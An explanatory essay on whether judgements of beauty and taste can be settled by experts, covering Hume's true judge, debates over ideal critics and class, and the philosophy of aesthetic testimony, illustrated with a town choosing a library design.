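| Claim | Does the answer depend on what the person asking likes? | Who could help |
|---|---|---|
| The roof will carry the snow. | No | A structural engineer |
| Afternoon glare will make the desks hard to use. | No, if it means that readers will struggle to see the page | A lighting consultant, and people who work at similar desks |
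| Most residents will like the front. | No, it depends on what the residents like | Someone who runs surveys |
| It is good architecture. | No for the plan and the daylight, disputed for beauty | Architects and users for the plan, critics for what to look at in the front |
| The town should build it. | Partly, since people want different things from a library | Several experts, once the town has stated its aim |

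The second step can't settle the fourth claim for anyone who doesn't already know whether realists or relativists are right about beauty. Realists think the answer to "Is the front beautiful?" is the same whoever asks, while relativists think it can change. The method still narrows the dispute. Residents who thought they disagreed about architecture may discover that they agree about the front and are actually arguing about whether the children's room is too far from the door.

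Sibley's examples also show why judging the parts separately isn't enough. A colour can be attractive by itself but ruin a picture. A library's front, staircase and reading room can each be handsome but look terrible together, so even after we split the question, somebody still has to look at the whole building.

For the fifth claim, the town might say it wants seats for 60 readers, low heating bills and a total cost under $6 million. Engineers and cost estimators could then say whether this design would meet those aims. If the town also wanted a building that people would travel to see, a different design might be better. Which of these aims to pursue is a political question.

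### Legibility, acoustics, grammar and salt

Legibility can be tested, though designers often argue about lettering as if it were all a matter of taste. A library could put up two versions of a sign, ask people to read them from 20 metres away, and count the mistakes. A designer who loves thin grey letters has to accept the result. The results will vary with people's eyesight, so the library needs to define "legible enough", for example as readable by most visitors over 75. Which sign is more elegant is a separate question, and the designer may be a good person to ask.

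Acoustics also involves both technical competence and taste. An acoustician can measure a room's reverberation time, which is how long a sound takes to fall by 60 decibels after its source stops. A long reverberation time can make an organ sound magnificent and a lecture hard to follow, so whether it is good depends on what the room is for. Even two organists who agree about the purpose might prefer different reverberation times. The acoustician can tell them how to get either, but can't determine by measurement which organist is right.

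Grammar is a harder case because people's habits create the rules. In parts of the American South, "I might could go" is ordinary English, while an editor in London would probably mark it as an error. Contextualism works well here because "correct" means correct in a particular variety of English, so a Southern speaker and the editor can both be right. The answer still doesn't depend on what the person asking likes, since a linguist can tell someone who hates the expression that people in a certain town use it. Whether to write it in a job application depends on what the applicant wants to achieve, and whether it is charming is a matter of taste.

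A chef's advice about salt can be technical too. If a litre of stock contains 6 grams of salt and half the water boils away, the remaining stock will have 12 grams per litre. Stock that is perfectly seasoned at the start will therefore probably taste too salty at the end, and a beginner should believe a chef who says so. Whether the finished soup needs more salt depends on who is eating it. The chef may know what most customers like, but a diner who prefers bland soup isn't making a mistake.

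The chef might also say that a little more salt would bring out the herbs. This is partly a claim about what the diner will notice, and it could be true even if the diner has always asked for less salt. The diner can find out by adding a pinch to one spoonful.

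## Are some people better judges of beauty than others?

A diner who tries soup with extra salt and still prefers it without can't be wrong about that preference. Hume accepted this in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) and tried to explain how some people could nevertheless have better taste than others. Philosophers still argue about whether he succeeded.

### Why some preferences seem absurd

Hume distinguishes opinions from "sentiments", his word for feelings such as pleasure and disgust. Opinions are about something beyond themselves, so among a thousand different opinions on one subject, only one can be true. Feelings don't represent anything in the object, so a thousand people can feel differently about a poem without anyone being mistaken. This seems to imply that people should be content with their own feelings and not try to correct anyone else's.

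But hardly anyone follows this advice unless the works are close in merit. Hume says that calling the minor poet John Ogilby the equal of Milton would seem as foolish as saying that a molehill is as high as Tenerife. He thought it just as absurd to call John Bunyan the equal of the essayist Joseph Addison, yet far more people now read Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* than read Addison. A preference may seem absurd only because of what educated people admire at the time.

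Hume therefore needs another reason to prefer some feelings to others, and he looks for it in human nature. He thinks certain qualities naturally please people, though illness, distraction or inexperience can stop them from doing so. Nobody with a fever would insist on judging flavours. People call the colour that a healthy eye sees in daylight an object's true colour, even if they think colour exists only in the mind. Similarly, he thinks the feelings of people whose faculties are in good order can set a standard for beauty.

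### What the key in the cask proves

To explain what good order involves, Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a supposedly excellent wine from a cask. Both say it is good, except that one says it tastes slightly of leather and the other says it tastes of iron. Everyone laughs at them. But when the cask is empty, there is an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

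Hume uses the story to illustrate "delicacy" of taste, which means letting nothing escape notice and perceiving every ingredient. The key found in the barrel is good evidence that the kinsmen had unusually fine palates, because they were unlikely to guess leather and iron by luck, and it can also convince bystanders who tasted neither.

However, each kinsman claimed both that the wine tasted of something odd and that this made it worse. The key supports only the first claim. Some wine lovers use "leather" as praise for an old red, and a drinker who tasted the leather and enjoyed it would have as fine a palate as the kinsman who complained. Someone who couldn't taste it might enjoy the wine more than either of them. Hume admits that a very delicate palate can be a great inconvenience to its owner and the owner's friends, though he thinks delicacy about art is always desirable.

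Hume does have an argument that could persuade the people who laughed. If one of them tastes a wine with a strong leather flavor and dislikes it, he has accepted that leather spoils wine. The thong proves there was leather in the cask, so he should conclude that he missed a fault because his palate is dull. The argument is clever because it relies on the man's own taste instead of the kinsmen's.

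The argument fails if a quality is unpleasant in large amounts but pleasant in small ones. Hardly anyone would enjoy a spoonful of salt, but that doesn't show a pinch spoils soup. Sibley's examples raise the same difficulty for art, since a pale colour can improve one picture and ruin another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* adds that knowing a rule about iron in wine might help someone predict how pleasant a wine will be, but wouldn't make them feel displeasure at the taste.

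### Who are the true judges?

Delicacy is one of the five marks of Hume's "true judge". The table lists them, along with what he says goes wrong when each is missing. The checks in the last column apply his idea today.

| Mark of a true judge | What happens without it | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Delicacy | The critic notices only obvious qualities | Make small changes to a work and see if the critic finds them |
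| Practice | The verdict is confused and hesitant | Ask how many works of this kind the critic has studied |
| Comparison | The critic admires trivial beauties | Ask how wide a range of works the critic knows |
| Freedom from prejudice | Friendship, envy or local custom distorts the critic's feelings | Hide the artist's name |
| Good sense | The critic misses how the parts serve the whole | Ask what each part is for |

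Practice includes returning to the same work. Hume says a first reading brings a "flutter or hurry of thought", and some showy works please at first but soon become tiresome. He concludes that the joint verdict of people with all five marks is the true standard of taste and beauty.

Hume also relies on the test of time. In his day, readers in Paris and London still admired Homer, who had pleased readers in Athens and Rome two thousand years earlier. A bad poet may become fashionable through authority or prejudice, but Hume expects foreigners and later generations to see the faults. This is sensible, because people who never met the poet were neither his friends nor his rivals. But their opinions aren't completely independent, since schools teach each generation which poets to admire. Psychologists have run experiments on whether lasting fame reflects quality.

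Even true judges won't agree about everything. Hume expects a reader's favourite author to be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty. One person loves comedy and another tragedy, and most people find it easier to enjoy stories about customs like their own. He considers these differences blameless and compares choosing a favourite author to choosing a friend. He thinks a critic can have a favourite style but is mistaken to condemn all the others. He is less tolerant about morality, and says a poem is worse if it portrays vicious behaviour without disapproval.

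So the true judges might agree that Ovid and Tacitus are both excellent, but they couldn't tell a fifty-year-old which one to love.

### Is Hume arguing in a circle?

It is circular to define good art as what true judges admire and true judges as the people who admire good art. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, earlier commentators often made this objection, but more recent ones usually follow Peter Kivy (1967), who thinks the five marks of a true judge avoid the circle. An outsider can look for practice or freedom from prejudice without first knowing which works are good. The problem Kivy sees instead is that someone must judge whether a critic is delicate *enough* or has made the *right* comparisons, and those are also questions of value.

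Hume replies that whether someone has good sense and is free from prejudice is a question of fact, so people who disagree about it can settle the matter with evidence. This seems mostly right. The checks in the table are imperfect, as an engineer's exams are, but an outsider can use them without agreeing with the critic's verdicts. They show that a critic is attentive, experienced and fair, but not that everyone else should like what the critic likes.

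A second puzzle is that Hume seems to offer two standards. Early in the essay, the standard is the "rules of art", generalisations about what has pleased people everywhere. Later, it is the joint verdict of true judges. Jeffrey Wieand argues that the rules must be the real standard, because judges can be wrong, and that the judges are just a good guide to the rules.

Shelley (1994), in *Hume's Double Standard of Taste*, thinks Hume's two standards, the rules of art and the verdicts of true judges, can never conflict. True judges recognise great works first and point out their qualities to everyone else. Once a work is generally admired, people can study it to work out the rules, so the rules describe what the judges were responding to. Hume still needs the judges because he never says what the rules are.

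Shelley also explains why the verdict must be joint. Suppose Ana prefers one poem, Ben prefers another, and a true judge agrees with Ana. Ben can say that the judge shares her temperament, but this gets harder to believe as more judges side with her. If the difference were blameless and each judge were equally likely to prefer either poem, five judges would all side with Ana only about 3% of the time. But this calculation assumes that the judges' temperaments vary independently. Five fifty-year-old judges might all prefer Tacitus to Ovid because of their age, which is a blameless reason.

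Shelley reads Hume's true judges as ideal figures who never make mistakes. He points out that Hume altered the story of the cask. In Cervantes, the kinsmen only report what they taste, but in Hume each says the wine would be good without one odd flavour. Each is partly wrong, because each missed the flavour the other noticed. If even these two lack perfect delicacy, probably nobody has it. Other scholars think Hume meant real people. Either way, the town can consult only real critics, so if Shelley is right, the most it can get is evidence of what ideal critics would say.

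### Why care what ideal critics enjoy?

Suppose every ideal critic loves a certain string quartet, but someone who listens to pop songs finds it dull. The pop listener already has plenty of songs to love. Jerrold Levinson thinks the "real problem" for Hume is to explain why someone who isn't an ideal critic should care what ideal critics enjoy.

Levinson's answer starts with masterpieces, works whose lasting appeal suggests that they can give people unusually rewarding experiences. Ideal critics can appreciate these masterpieces fully, so when they recommend something less famous, it probably offers similar rewards. According to *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal* (Riggle 2013), Levinson thinks a work's aesthetic value is roughly its capacity to give ideal critics experiences that are rewarding in themselves. He concludes that people who want aesthetic value should try to develop responses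 like those of ideal critics.

This is a good reason for the resident to listen to the quartet a few more times, but a weaker reason to spend years learning to love it. Someone who has come to love quartets may say they are more rewarding than pop songs, and can at least compare the two. But learning to love quartets may also have changed how that person hears pop songs.

The essayist Scott Alexander doubts that refined taste brings more pleasure. In *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, he observes that tasteful people spend much of their time criticising each other's art, and that his small daughter gets more joy from the song "Choo Choo Train" than he remembers getting from anything. Levinson could reply that other things besides joy make an experience rewarding. Few adults would want to return to a two-year-old's taste in music, even if the same delight came with it.

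### Would everyone end up with the same taste?

Levinson also worries that people who became ideal critics would lose their individuality, because ideal critics all prefer the same works. Alexander Nehamas calls a world where everyone finds beauty in the same places a "nightmare".

Levinson offers three replies, and Riggle finds problems with all of them:

- Ideal critics would have different histories, since each would once have loved different lesser works. But Levinson defines an aesthetic personality as a set of preferences, and a person's history isn't one of their preferences.
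- They could have different favourites among equally great works. But he would have to show that these choices are part of someone's aesthetic personality and not just a passing mood.
- They could experience the same work differently. But people who agree about an enormous range of works probably experience them in much the same way.

The second reply seems better than Riggle allows. Hume's readers of Ovid and Tacitus have preferences that last for years and suit their characters, so these aren't just passing moods.

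In *On the Aesthetic Ideal*, Riggle (2015) doesn't think losing a unique taste is a serious objection. He asks what would be so bad about a world in which everyone genuinely loved the same things. In that world, he would like every room and every song. It would be worse if people only pretended to love them. He also imagines someone choosing Brahms over Schubert just because another person with identical taste has chosen Schubert, and can't see why this would be a good reason.

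Riggle's own objection is about love. He imagines that Oliver, who loves Proust, the painter Morandi and the band Radiohead, meets an ideal critic who offers to perfect his taste. Oliver would mind losing his favourites because they are part of how he understands himself, though he wouldn't mind if thousands of people shared them. Beauty can also make people less interested in looking elsewhere. The painter Charles Burchfield wrote that the nature around his home was all the beauty he wished for, and that he didn't envy the Italians their skies.

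An ideal critic is supposed to appreciate everything worth appreciating. Riggle doubts that one person could love Proust, ball gowns, Hemingway and death metal. The critic might admire them all and love only a few, but Riggle suspects that people who set their attachments aside lose something essential to appreciation.

This is a strong objection to modeling one's whole life on the ideal critic, though Riggle notes that Hume never proposed doing so. It is a much weaker objection to taking a critic's advice about what to read next, since Oliver can try Hemingway without giving up Proust.

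### Does taste just reflect social class?

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu offered a less flattering explanation of why critics agree. *Affect and Taste*, by Ashwood and Bell, summarises the argument of his book *Distinction*: taste in music and art reflects a class position that people develop early in life and that becomes so ingrained it is difficult to change. Bourdieu drew on surveys from 1960s France that compared people's preferences with their occupations and education. Bach's *The Well-Tempered Clavier* appealed mainly to highly educated people, while *The Blue Danube* was more popular with the working class.

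These survey results don't settle whether Bach is better than Strauss. Educated people might praise Bach because it sets them apart. Or they might be better judges of music because they had more money for lessons and more time for concerts, which gave them more of the practice and comparison that Hume thought good judges need. Either explanation fits the results, and both could be partly true.

Bourdieu's claim still weakens the case for trusting critics. If most of them grew up in similar homes and went to similar schools, their judgments are less independent than they look.

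A better test than Bourdieu's surveys would compare people from different classes who had spent the same amount of time listening to Bach. If they came to love him about equally often, practice would be the more likely explanation, while a large remaining gap would make class look more important. Taste doesn't always divide people by class. Ashwood and Bell studied traditional music in an English pub and an Irish one, and describe how it can reach singing patrons from different classes.

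### Is good taste a set of made-up rules?

Alexander started a debate about similar suspicions in December 2024, shortly after running a quiz that mixed AI-generated pictures with human-made ones. In *Friendly And Hostile Analogies For Taste*, he compares taste to physics, fashion and grammar, among other things. He is most sympathetic to comparing it to a priesthood whose rules have "semi-fake justifications". For example, people say white socks with black shoes look jarring, but consider a white shirt with a black tie classy. He suspects that somebody invented the rule about socks, and that the combination began to look jarring only after people had learned the rule.

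Alexander argues that taste changes too quickly to reflect human nature. Sophisticated people admired ornate Beaux-Arts buildings in 1930 and would have laughed at anyone who built one in 1950. He also points out that architects often hate each other's work, that political quarrels shaped modern architecture, and that hoaxes and blind tests tend to embarrass experts.

Hume could accept much of this. He expected bad work to be fashionable for a while, and claimed only that good poetry and oratory win approval in the long run. But a town choosing a library design has to rely on what architects think now, because it can't wait two hundred years to see if they were right.

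People who care about taste often say that they *feel* something is wrong with a tasteless building. Alexander answers that people also wince at bad grammar, though many grammatical rules are arbitrary. In *a matter of taste*, Zvi Mowshowitz uses the same comparison to defend taste. He argues that styles are like grammars in that each can be valid, but some works within a style are better than others. On this view, an expert on Gothic churches may be able to tell the town which of two Gothic designs is better, but that expertise doesn't settle whether the library should be Gothic.

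Another critic, Frank Lantz, objected that a work of art can't be separated from its context, including the earlier works it responds to. Alexander (2026), in *Contra Everyone On Taste*, replies that people use "taste" for at least eight things, such as sensory delight, novelty and fashion, and that lumping these together keeps people from thinking clearly about any of them. He wishes some restaurant critics would taste food without knowing where it came from, because only those critics could discover that a family restaurant makes a better steak than a famous one. He also imagines a visitor who is awed by a Renaissance-style statue and then reads that it was mass-produced in about 1995 for rich dentists. He doesn't see why the visitor's awe was a mistake.

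Two replies defend the role of context in judgments of taste. *Art Is Always Experienced in A Narrative Frame* points out that people who know a wine is expensive genuinely enjoy it more. *Cutting Through Aesthetic Materialism* argues that knowing a chef is Sardinian tells diners which qualities to look for.

The Sardinian example is more convincing than the wine example. Knowing about Sardinian cooking can help diners notice something that is really in the dish and point it out to others. Knowing that a wine is expensive doesn't help them do this with its flavour. Hume similarly wants critics to forget their friendship or rivalry with the author, but also to imagine themselves as the work's intended audience. A critic could therefore judge the library designs without seeing the architects' names, but would still need to know that one room is for toddlers.

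Alexander later conceded that part of taste is real. *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* begins with the flashy metaphors in AI-written fiction. In it, he defines bad taste as overusing easy tricks that almost everyone naturally likes, until people who know the form well find them irritating. Good taste leaves the tricks out so that people can notice subtler things. But he asks why this is an improvement if most people end up surrounded by buildings that only a few connoisseurs can enjoy.

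The blogger Ozy argues that refining your taste doesn't usually stop you from enjoying the things you already love. In *Critically acclaimed art is also popular*, Ozy points out that critics' lists of the greatest films include *The Godfather* and *Singin' in the Rain*, as well as a three-and-a-half-hour film about a housewife. Ozy thinks that people who care about an art form often like more things than everyone else, because they enjoy the strange works along with the popular ones.

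These lists are weaker evidence about new buildings. A film usually has to be famous before enough critics will vote for it, so the lists leave out most films that critics admired and the public ignored.

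## Is it wrong to call a work good on a critic's word?

Anyone who has read the critics' lists can report that critics admire *The Godfather*. But "It's a beautiful film, though I haven't seen it" sounds odd, while "The bus stop is on Main Street, though I haven't seen it" sounds fine, even if both speakers are repeating what a trustworthy friend told them.

If you call a film good and then admit that you haven't seen it, the admission seems only to draw attention to what is wrong with the remark, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. You would expect the admission to help, because it stops listeners from assuming that you have seen the film. Someone who says "Jill has four cars" can prevent a similar misunderstanding by adding that she may have more.

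Philosophers disagree about whether the fault lies in calling a work good on a critic's word or in believing that it is good. Pessimists about aesthetic testimony think people can't legitimately form an aesthetic judgement on someone else's word, while optimists think they sometimes can.

### Kant's hundred voices and Wollheim's principle

Kant imagines a man who doesn't find a building, view or poem beautiful, although a hundred people praise it. In Kant's view, the man sees that "the agreement of others gives no valid proof" of beauty. *Varieties of Aesthetic Autonomy* (Martínez Marín 2024) quotes another passage, in which Kant says that people who want to show taste must judge for themselves and not grope about among other people's judgements.

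This is compatible with Kant's claim that anyone who calls a thing beautiful demands that everybody agree, if the demand is for other people to look at the thing themselves and feel the same pleasure, which they can't do just by taking the speaker's word.

Richard Wollheim gave the idea its best-known modern form in *Art and Its Objects* (1980). Under his "acquaintance principle", judgements of aesthetic value "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects", and people can't pass these judgements on to each other "except within very narrow limits".

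Whether the principle is controversial depends on what "judgement" means. If it means appreciation, such as enjoying a film's beauty as you watch, optimists accept the principle, since nobody can enjoy a film just by hearing that it is good. The dispute is mainly about whether you may *believe* the film is good on someone else's word.

As a rule about belief, the principle has many apparent exceptions. People who never met Audrey Hepburn can tell from a photograph that she was beautiful. People also form opinions about lost works. Iskra Fileva adds in *My Delicate Taste* that she can reasonably believe there are great poems in Chinese, though she has read none. Someone who read *The Red and the Black* thirty years ago may remember almost nothing except that it was good.

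Pessimists can answer some of these examples. They can allow photographs, limit the principle to particular works, and say that the reader of *The Red and the Black* is still relying on first-hand experience. Wollheim himself allowed a few exceptions. But a pessimist still has to explain why a rule against second-hand beliefs should apply to a film showing down the road but not to a lost play.

### Is the knowledge missing, or just off limits?

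In *How to be a Pessimist about Aesthetic Testimony* (2011), Robert Hopkins distinguishes two kinds of pessimism. "Unavailability" pessimists think that testimony gives the listener no aesthetic knowledge. "Unusability" pessimists think that it can, but that some further rule forbids people to base a belief on testimony.

Hopkins finds the obvious arguments for unavailability unconvincing. One is that there is no aesthetic knowledge to pass on, as some expressivists would say. But then it is unclear why pessimists tell people to go and look for themselves. Another is that critics disagree so much that nobody can tell which ones are reliable. But that much disagreement would also give viewers reason to doubt their own judgement, so they should have no opinion even after seeing a film.

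He also thinks that if aesthetic knowledge exists, testimony must be able to provide it under good enough conditions. Suppose you have checked a critic's verdicts on many films and found them nearly always right. Trusting the critic about the next film is then ordinary reasoning from experience. Pessimists who still think it would be wrong to adopt the critic's opinion need a rule of the second kind.

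Hopkins compares the seemingly strange idea of a rule against accepting knowledge to how specialists behave. A historian may consider a colleague's judgement as good as her own and still refuse to adopt the colleague's conclusion about a central question in her field until she has worked through the arguments. Settling such questions for herself is part of her job.

This comparison doesn't fully support Hopkins's view. It isn't clear that the historian would break any rule of her profession by saying, "I expect he's right, but I haven't checked," though she shouldn't publish the conclusion as her own finding. Hopkins also concedes that the historian's rule has a purpose the aesthetic one may lack, because specialists who insist on checking force each other to find mistakes.

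Hopkins considers two rules that might apply to beauty. One is Wollheim's principle, understood as a limit on which knowledge people may use. The other, which he calls the Requirement, is that people have a right to an aesthetic belief only if they grasp what makes it true. For instance, you would have a right to believe that a pot is beautiful only if you grasped how its shape, colour and texture make it so. If there were a formula for beauty, someone could work out why an unseen pot was beautiful. The Requirement would allow them to judge it beautiful on that basis, but Wollheim's principle wouldn't. Hopkins endorses neither rule, and leaves open why we would have to follow any such rule.

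### Does a friend's opinion still count after the film?

Pessimists also have to explain why it is fine to choose a film because a friend recommended it. Hopkins answers that the rule doesn't apply when nobody could follow it. You can't see every film before choosing one, and picking at random would be risky, so you may rely on your friend. But once you have seen the film, the rule applies again and you should ignore your friend's opinion. Hopkins thinks this is true even if you are still undecided about the film, and that optimists can't explain why.

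Fileva replies that a friend is usually no better at judging films than you are. The example should involve someone who is better. Suppose you see a film and think it equally likely to be good or bad. A critic who judges such films correctly 80% of the time, whether they are good or bad, says it is good. If there is a fact about whether the film is good, and the critic's mistakes are unrelated to what left you undecided, you should now be 80% confident that it is good. It would be strange to ignore the critic just because you had seen the film yourself.

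People do seem to rely on others' judgments of art. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Brian Laetz's observation that people often ask for other opinions when their own feelings about a work are mixed. Hopkins admits that he has no argument on this point that would persuade a determined optimist, someone who thinks it can be legitimate to call a work good on another person's word.

### Can you admire a painting you know nothing about?

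Daniel Whiting (2015), in *The Glass is Half Empty*, defends the view that testimony provides no aesthetic knowledge by looking at what people can reasonably do with a belief once they have it. When Dave tells Hayley that Kelly ran a marathon in under three hours, Hayley believes him and admires Kelly, which seems reasonable. Harry's friend tells him only that Rembrandt's *Abraham's Sacrifice* is good, and Harry believes it. It seems silly for Harry to admire the painting when he has never seen it and can't say anything about what makes it good.

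Whiting's argument has three steps:

1. If it is reasonable to believe that a painting is good, this belief should normally make it reasonable to admire the painting.
2. Harry's belief doesn't make it reasonable for him to admire the Rembrandt.
3. The best explanation is that Harry's belief isn't reasonable, and an unreasonable belief isn't knowledge.

Hayley didn't see the race, so her case counts against the objection that you can't reasonably admire something without experiencing it first. Whiting adds that if admiring paintings did require experiencing them, we would expect a similar requirement for thinking well of them.

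He also thinks people go to see films that reviewers praise because they believe the film is "supposed to be good" or is *probably* good, and he has no objection to either belief. He accepts that Harry might learn something from a friend who described the painting in detail, because Harry could use the description to judge the painting.

Fileva objects that Whiting's argument would rule out too much. If a trusted friend tells you only that a new colleague is admirable, you can reasonably believe it, though you might need to hear more before you felt any admiration.

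Whiting's own account of value strengthens this objection. He suggests that calling a painting good means saying it has features that give people a reason to admire it, but not which features. So Harry has nothing in particular to admire yet. That explains why his admiration is silly, but it isn't a reason to think his friend is wrong. Hayley did have something to admire, because Dave told her what Kelly had done. If Dave had said only that Kelly had done something admirable, Hayley could have believed him and waited for the details.

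Whiting does let Harry believe that the painting is probably good, and Fileva remarks that a view that allows this hardly counts as pessimism. After the engineer approved the library roof, the resident thought only that it would probably hold, and nobody would say that the resident had refused to listen. Whiting could answer that a stranger can tell you that it is raining, not just that it is probably raining. But this difference might exist only because strangers are more reliable about rain.

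### Why take a taxi to the finish line?

Other philosophers care less about whether second-hand beliefs are true than about what people miss by settling for them. Alison Hills imagines the editor of the film magazine *Sight and Sound* telling Evelyn that *Citizen Kane* is one of the greatest films ever made. Hills thinks it would be odd for Evelyn to just take his word and become confident that the film is excellent.

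Even if the editor is right, Evelyn doesn't understand why the film is good. Martínez Marín explains that Hills regards this understanding as a kind of mastery, which people generally can't get from testimony alone. Someone who understands Velázquez's *Las Meninas*, for example, can explain how its complex perspective makes it enigmatic, and will probably also be better at judging related paintings. *Aesthetic Testimony and Aesthetic Concepts* (2024) connects this understanding with concepts, some of which are too fine-grained for certain kinds of testimony to teach.

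Jäger made a similar complaint about deferring to teachers, and it is more serious in art. Someone who hires an engineer mainly wants a roof that won't fall down. Evelyn presumably wants what she would get from watching *Citizen Kane*, and a correct opinion of it gives her very little of that. Optimists can agree, and one of them, Aaron Meskin, accepts that testimony may never provide aesthetic experience or appreciation. Pessimists still need to argue that it is wrong for Evelyn to hold her belief, and not just that the belief is less valuable than watching the film.

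Relying on critics could also stop people from developing their own taste, a worry that Madeleine Ransom and Errol Lord each raise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such reliance to giving a child a calculator instead of letting the child work out the sum. Ransom and Lord both accept that complete novices may need to defer at first. Rebecca Wallbank and Andrew Reisner go further and argue that accepting someone's verdict can encourage people to investigate, especially if they lack confidence in their own judgement.

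In *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement*, Nguyen asks why people rewatch films, point out details and argue about what is truly great, as if they wanted to get the right answer, yet avoid asking an expert, which seems to be the easiest way to get it. Nguyen explains this by comparing appreciation to a game. Players try to win, but often they play because they enjoy playing. Similarly, people who look at art try to judge it correctly, but most of the value comes from looking, interpreting and exploring. Nguyen therefore compares a person who defers to a critic to a marathon runner who takes a taxi to the finish line.

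He also argues that seeing a work for yourself isn't enough. His example is Brandon, who goes round every museum with an audio tour. Brandon looks where the narrator tells him to look, and accepts the narrator's opinion of a painting only when he can see the qualities described. He never looks for anything else or forms an opinion without a guide. Brandon satisfies Wollheim's principle but seems to be missing something important.

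Kate has the opposite problem. She thinks hard about the films she sees, but she calls *Justice League* boring without having seen it, because she disliked the studio's earlier superhero films. Nguyen wouldn't accept that verdict, but he would still rather have her aesthetic life than Brandon's.

In *Art as a Shelter from Science* (2023), Nguyen adds that people could rely on others' aesthetic judgments, but have adopted social norms against doing so, much as players accept the rules of a game.

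The comparison with games faces two good objections. First, a runner who takes a taxi misses the race, but someone who believes a critic can still watch the film, and now has more reason to. Second, Fileva points out that people who look up a crossword answer don't keep insisting that their own answer was right. People who disagree with a critic often keep insisting that they are right, even after they have seen the film.

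Nguyen has nevertheless given a convincing reason why it would be sad to leave all your opinions about art to critics. That reason applies only to people who want to work out their own judgments. A museum that needs to know by Friday which of two paintings to buy can reasonably ask an expert.

### Are critics just unreliable?

Meskin thinks the ordinary rules for trusting people also apply to beauty, but that people who give opinions about beauty are less trustworthy than people who give directions. Some praise things out of snobbery, and others lack the education to judge them. On his view, a reliable critic's word could in principle be as good as anyone's word about another subject.

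Meskin's account would explain why people should ignore most of what strangers say about films, but it doesn't fully explain why deferring to good critics seems odd. Allan Hazlett imagines asking a friend who knows a lot about art whether the Rothko Chapel is a masterpiece, and believing her when she says yes. Many philosophers think something is wrong with this too. Meskin could reply that it is hard to know how much the friend's knowledge is worth, particularly if art is what Nguyen calls a cognitive island. But then people's trust in their own taste would also need defending.

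In *Aesthetic Testimony* (2023), Jon Robson defends optimism more fully. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, pessimists contrast testimony about beauty with testimony about most other things, and hearing about a work with experiencing it. Robson denies that either contrast makes testimony a bad basis for aesthetic beliefs.

He first argues that optimism should be the default. On his view, the nature of belief allows people to believe whatever meets a general standard, such as being true or being something they are in a position to know. If opinions about beauty are beliefs, no extra rule can forbid getting them from critics. The reviewer finds this suspicious because a particular kind of thing can be subject to extra conditions. For example, an ordinary licence is enough to drive a car but not a bus.

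Robson explains the Rothko Chapel case using contextualism about knowledge, the view that how much evidence you need to count as knowing something depends on the situation. If the question matters a lot and you could easily see the chapel yourself, your friend's word may not be enough. The same would be true of an important question outside art. The reviewer asks whose interests set the standard. If the interests of the person asking set it, deferring should seem fine when that person hardly cares about art, but it isn't obvious that it does.

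Robson also explains why it is odd to call a film gripping if you haven't seen it. Judging art well takes intelligence and a good eye, and people can show that they have these by stating their opinions. This wouldn't work if anybody could repeat a critic's opinion, so, Robson argues, we have a rule that speakers must rely on their own judgement. The reviewer objects that a person who calls a musical "marvellously subtle" may just be mouthing off. Also, someone who calls a film gripping while admitting they haven't seen it would probably fool nobody, yet the remark still sounds odd.

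### When is it in your interest to defer?

Fileva limits her optimism to people who are better qualified to judge than you are. Her main example comes from Rebecca West's novel *The Fountain Overflows*. Miss Beevor, an untalented violin teacher, is sure that her pupil Cordelia is a genius. She takes Cordelia to play for Hans Fechter, a famous teacher, and the bad playing angers him. Fileva thinks Miss Beevor could reasonably change her mind just because Fechter says so. Under the pessimists' rule, she would have to keep her opinion until she could hear for herself what was wrong. The example is strong because Cordelia could waste years trying to become a soloist.

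Fileva also points out that some aesthetic qualities are very hard to judge without special knowledge. If a resident thinks the library's front is strikingly original, but a historian knows of forty others like it, the resident should believe the historian.

She then explains why pessimism is tempting. Most of the time, people want to find things they enjoy, and deferring can make that harder. They may pressure themselves to like what critics praise, or enjoy their favourite books less after learning that good judges think them worthless. Deferring also means admitting that someone else is the better judge. Few people mind admitting this about cosmology, but most like to think they have good taste. Fileva mentions a well-known author who was offended that Netflix kept offering him popular shows instead of Pasolini's films. He eventually had to accept that its suggestions matched what he had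 been watching.

On this account, refusing to defer is often sensible, but deferring is still permissible. That seems right about favourite books and films, where little depends on being correct. Fileva adds that no one should accept just any judgement, even from a good judge. When the Tate Gallery exhibited a pile of bricks, some visitors were so baffled that it may have been reasonable for them not to take an expert's word that the work was good.

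### Do ordinary people agree with the pessimists?

Some pessimists argue that people avoid forming aesthetic opinions on someone else's word, and that this shows they accept a rule against it. Research on this is limited and doesn't clearly support the argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Andow's 2019 work suggests that ordinary people are more sceptical than most philosophers about testimony in general, and about aesthetic judgement in general. If so, their doubts about a critic may have little to do with any special rule for art.

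Robson questions whether people avoid second-hand opinions at all. He cites evidence that people are bad at telling where their aesthetic judgements came from, and that they get more of them from others than they realise. So someone who sincerely says "I make up my own mind about films" may be wrong.

Meskin offers another explanation, that people may distrust critics because they think beauty is relative to the viewer. This fits the survey by Cova and colleagues, in which few people said that only one side in a disagreement about beauty would be correct.

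### Why hang a Turner you can't enjoy?

In *The uses of aesthetic testimony*, Nguyen argues that philosophers have relied on too few examples. He describes four people who act on an expert's opinion of something they can't appreciate themselves.

| Who acts | What they do on an expert's word | How it seems to Nguyen |
|---|---|---|
| Tim, who didn't like a jazz album | Buys it and listens again because a musician friend calls it incredible | Fine |
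| A parent who hears nothing worthwhile in rap | Pays for a child's rap classes because a professor of music theory says rap is musically valuable | Fine |
| The head of a small museum, who can't see the beauty of a Turner | Buys it for the museum because art historians praise it | Fine |
| A rich collector, who can't see the beauty of a Turner either | Hangs it in the bedroom for life because art historians praise it | Absurd |

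Nguyen thinks it would still be odd for Tim to announce that the album *is* incredible, or for the parent to call rap brilliant. So it often seems fine to act on an expert's opinion even when it would sound wrong to repeat it as your own. But the collector says nothing to anyone, which suggests the problem isn't only about what people say.

The two Turners are also hard for Meskin and Robson to explain. If the problem were that experts are unreliable, buying the painting for the museum should be as foolish as buying it for the bedroom. If the problem were that people falsely advertise their good taste, buying it for the museum should be worse, because nobody else needs to see the bedroom.

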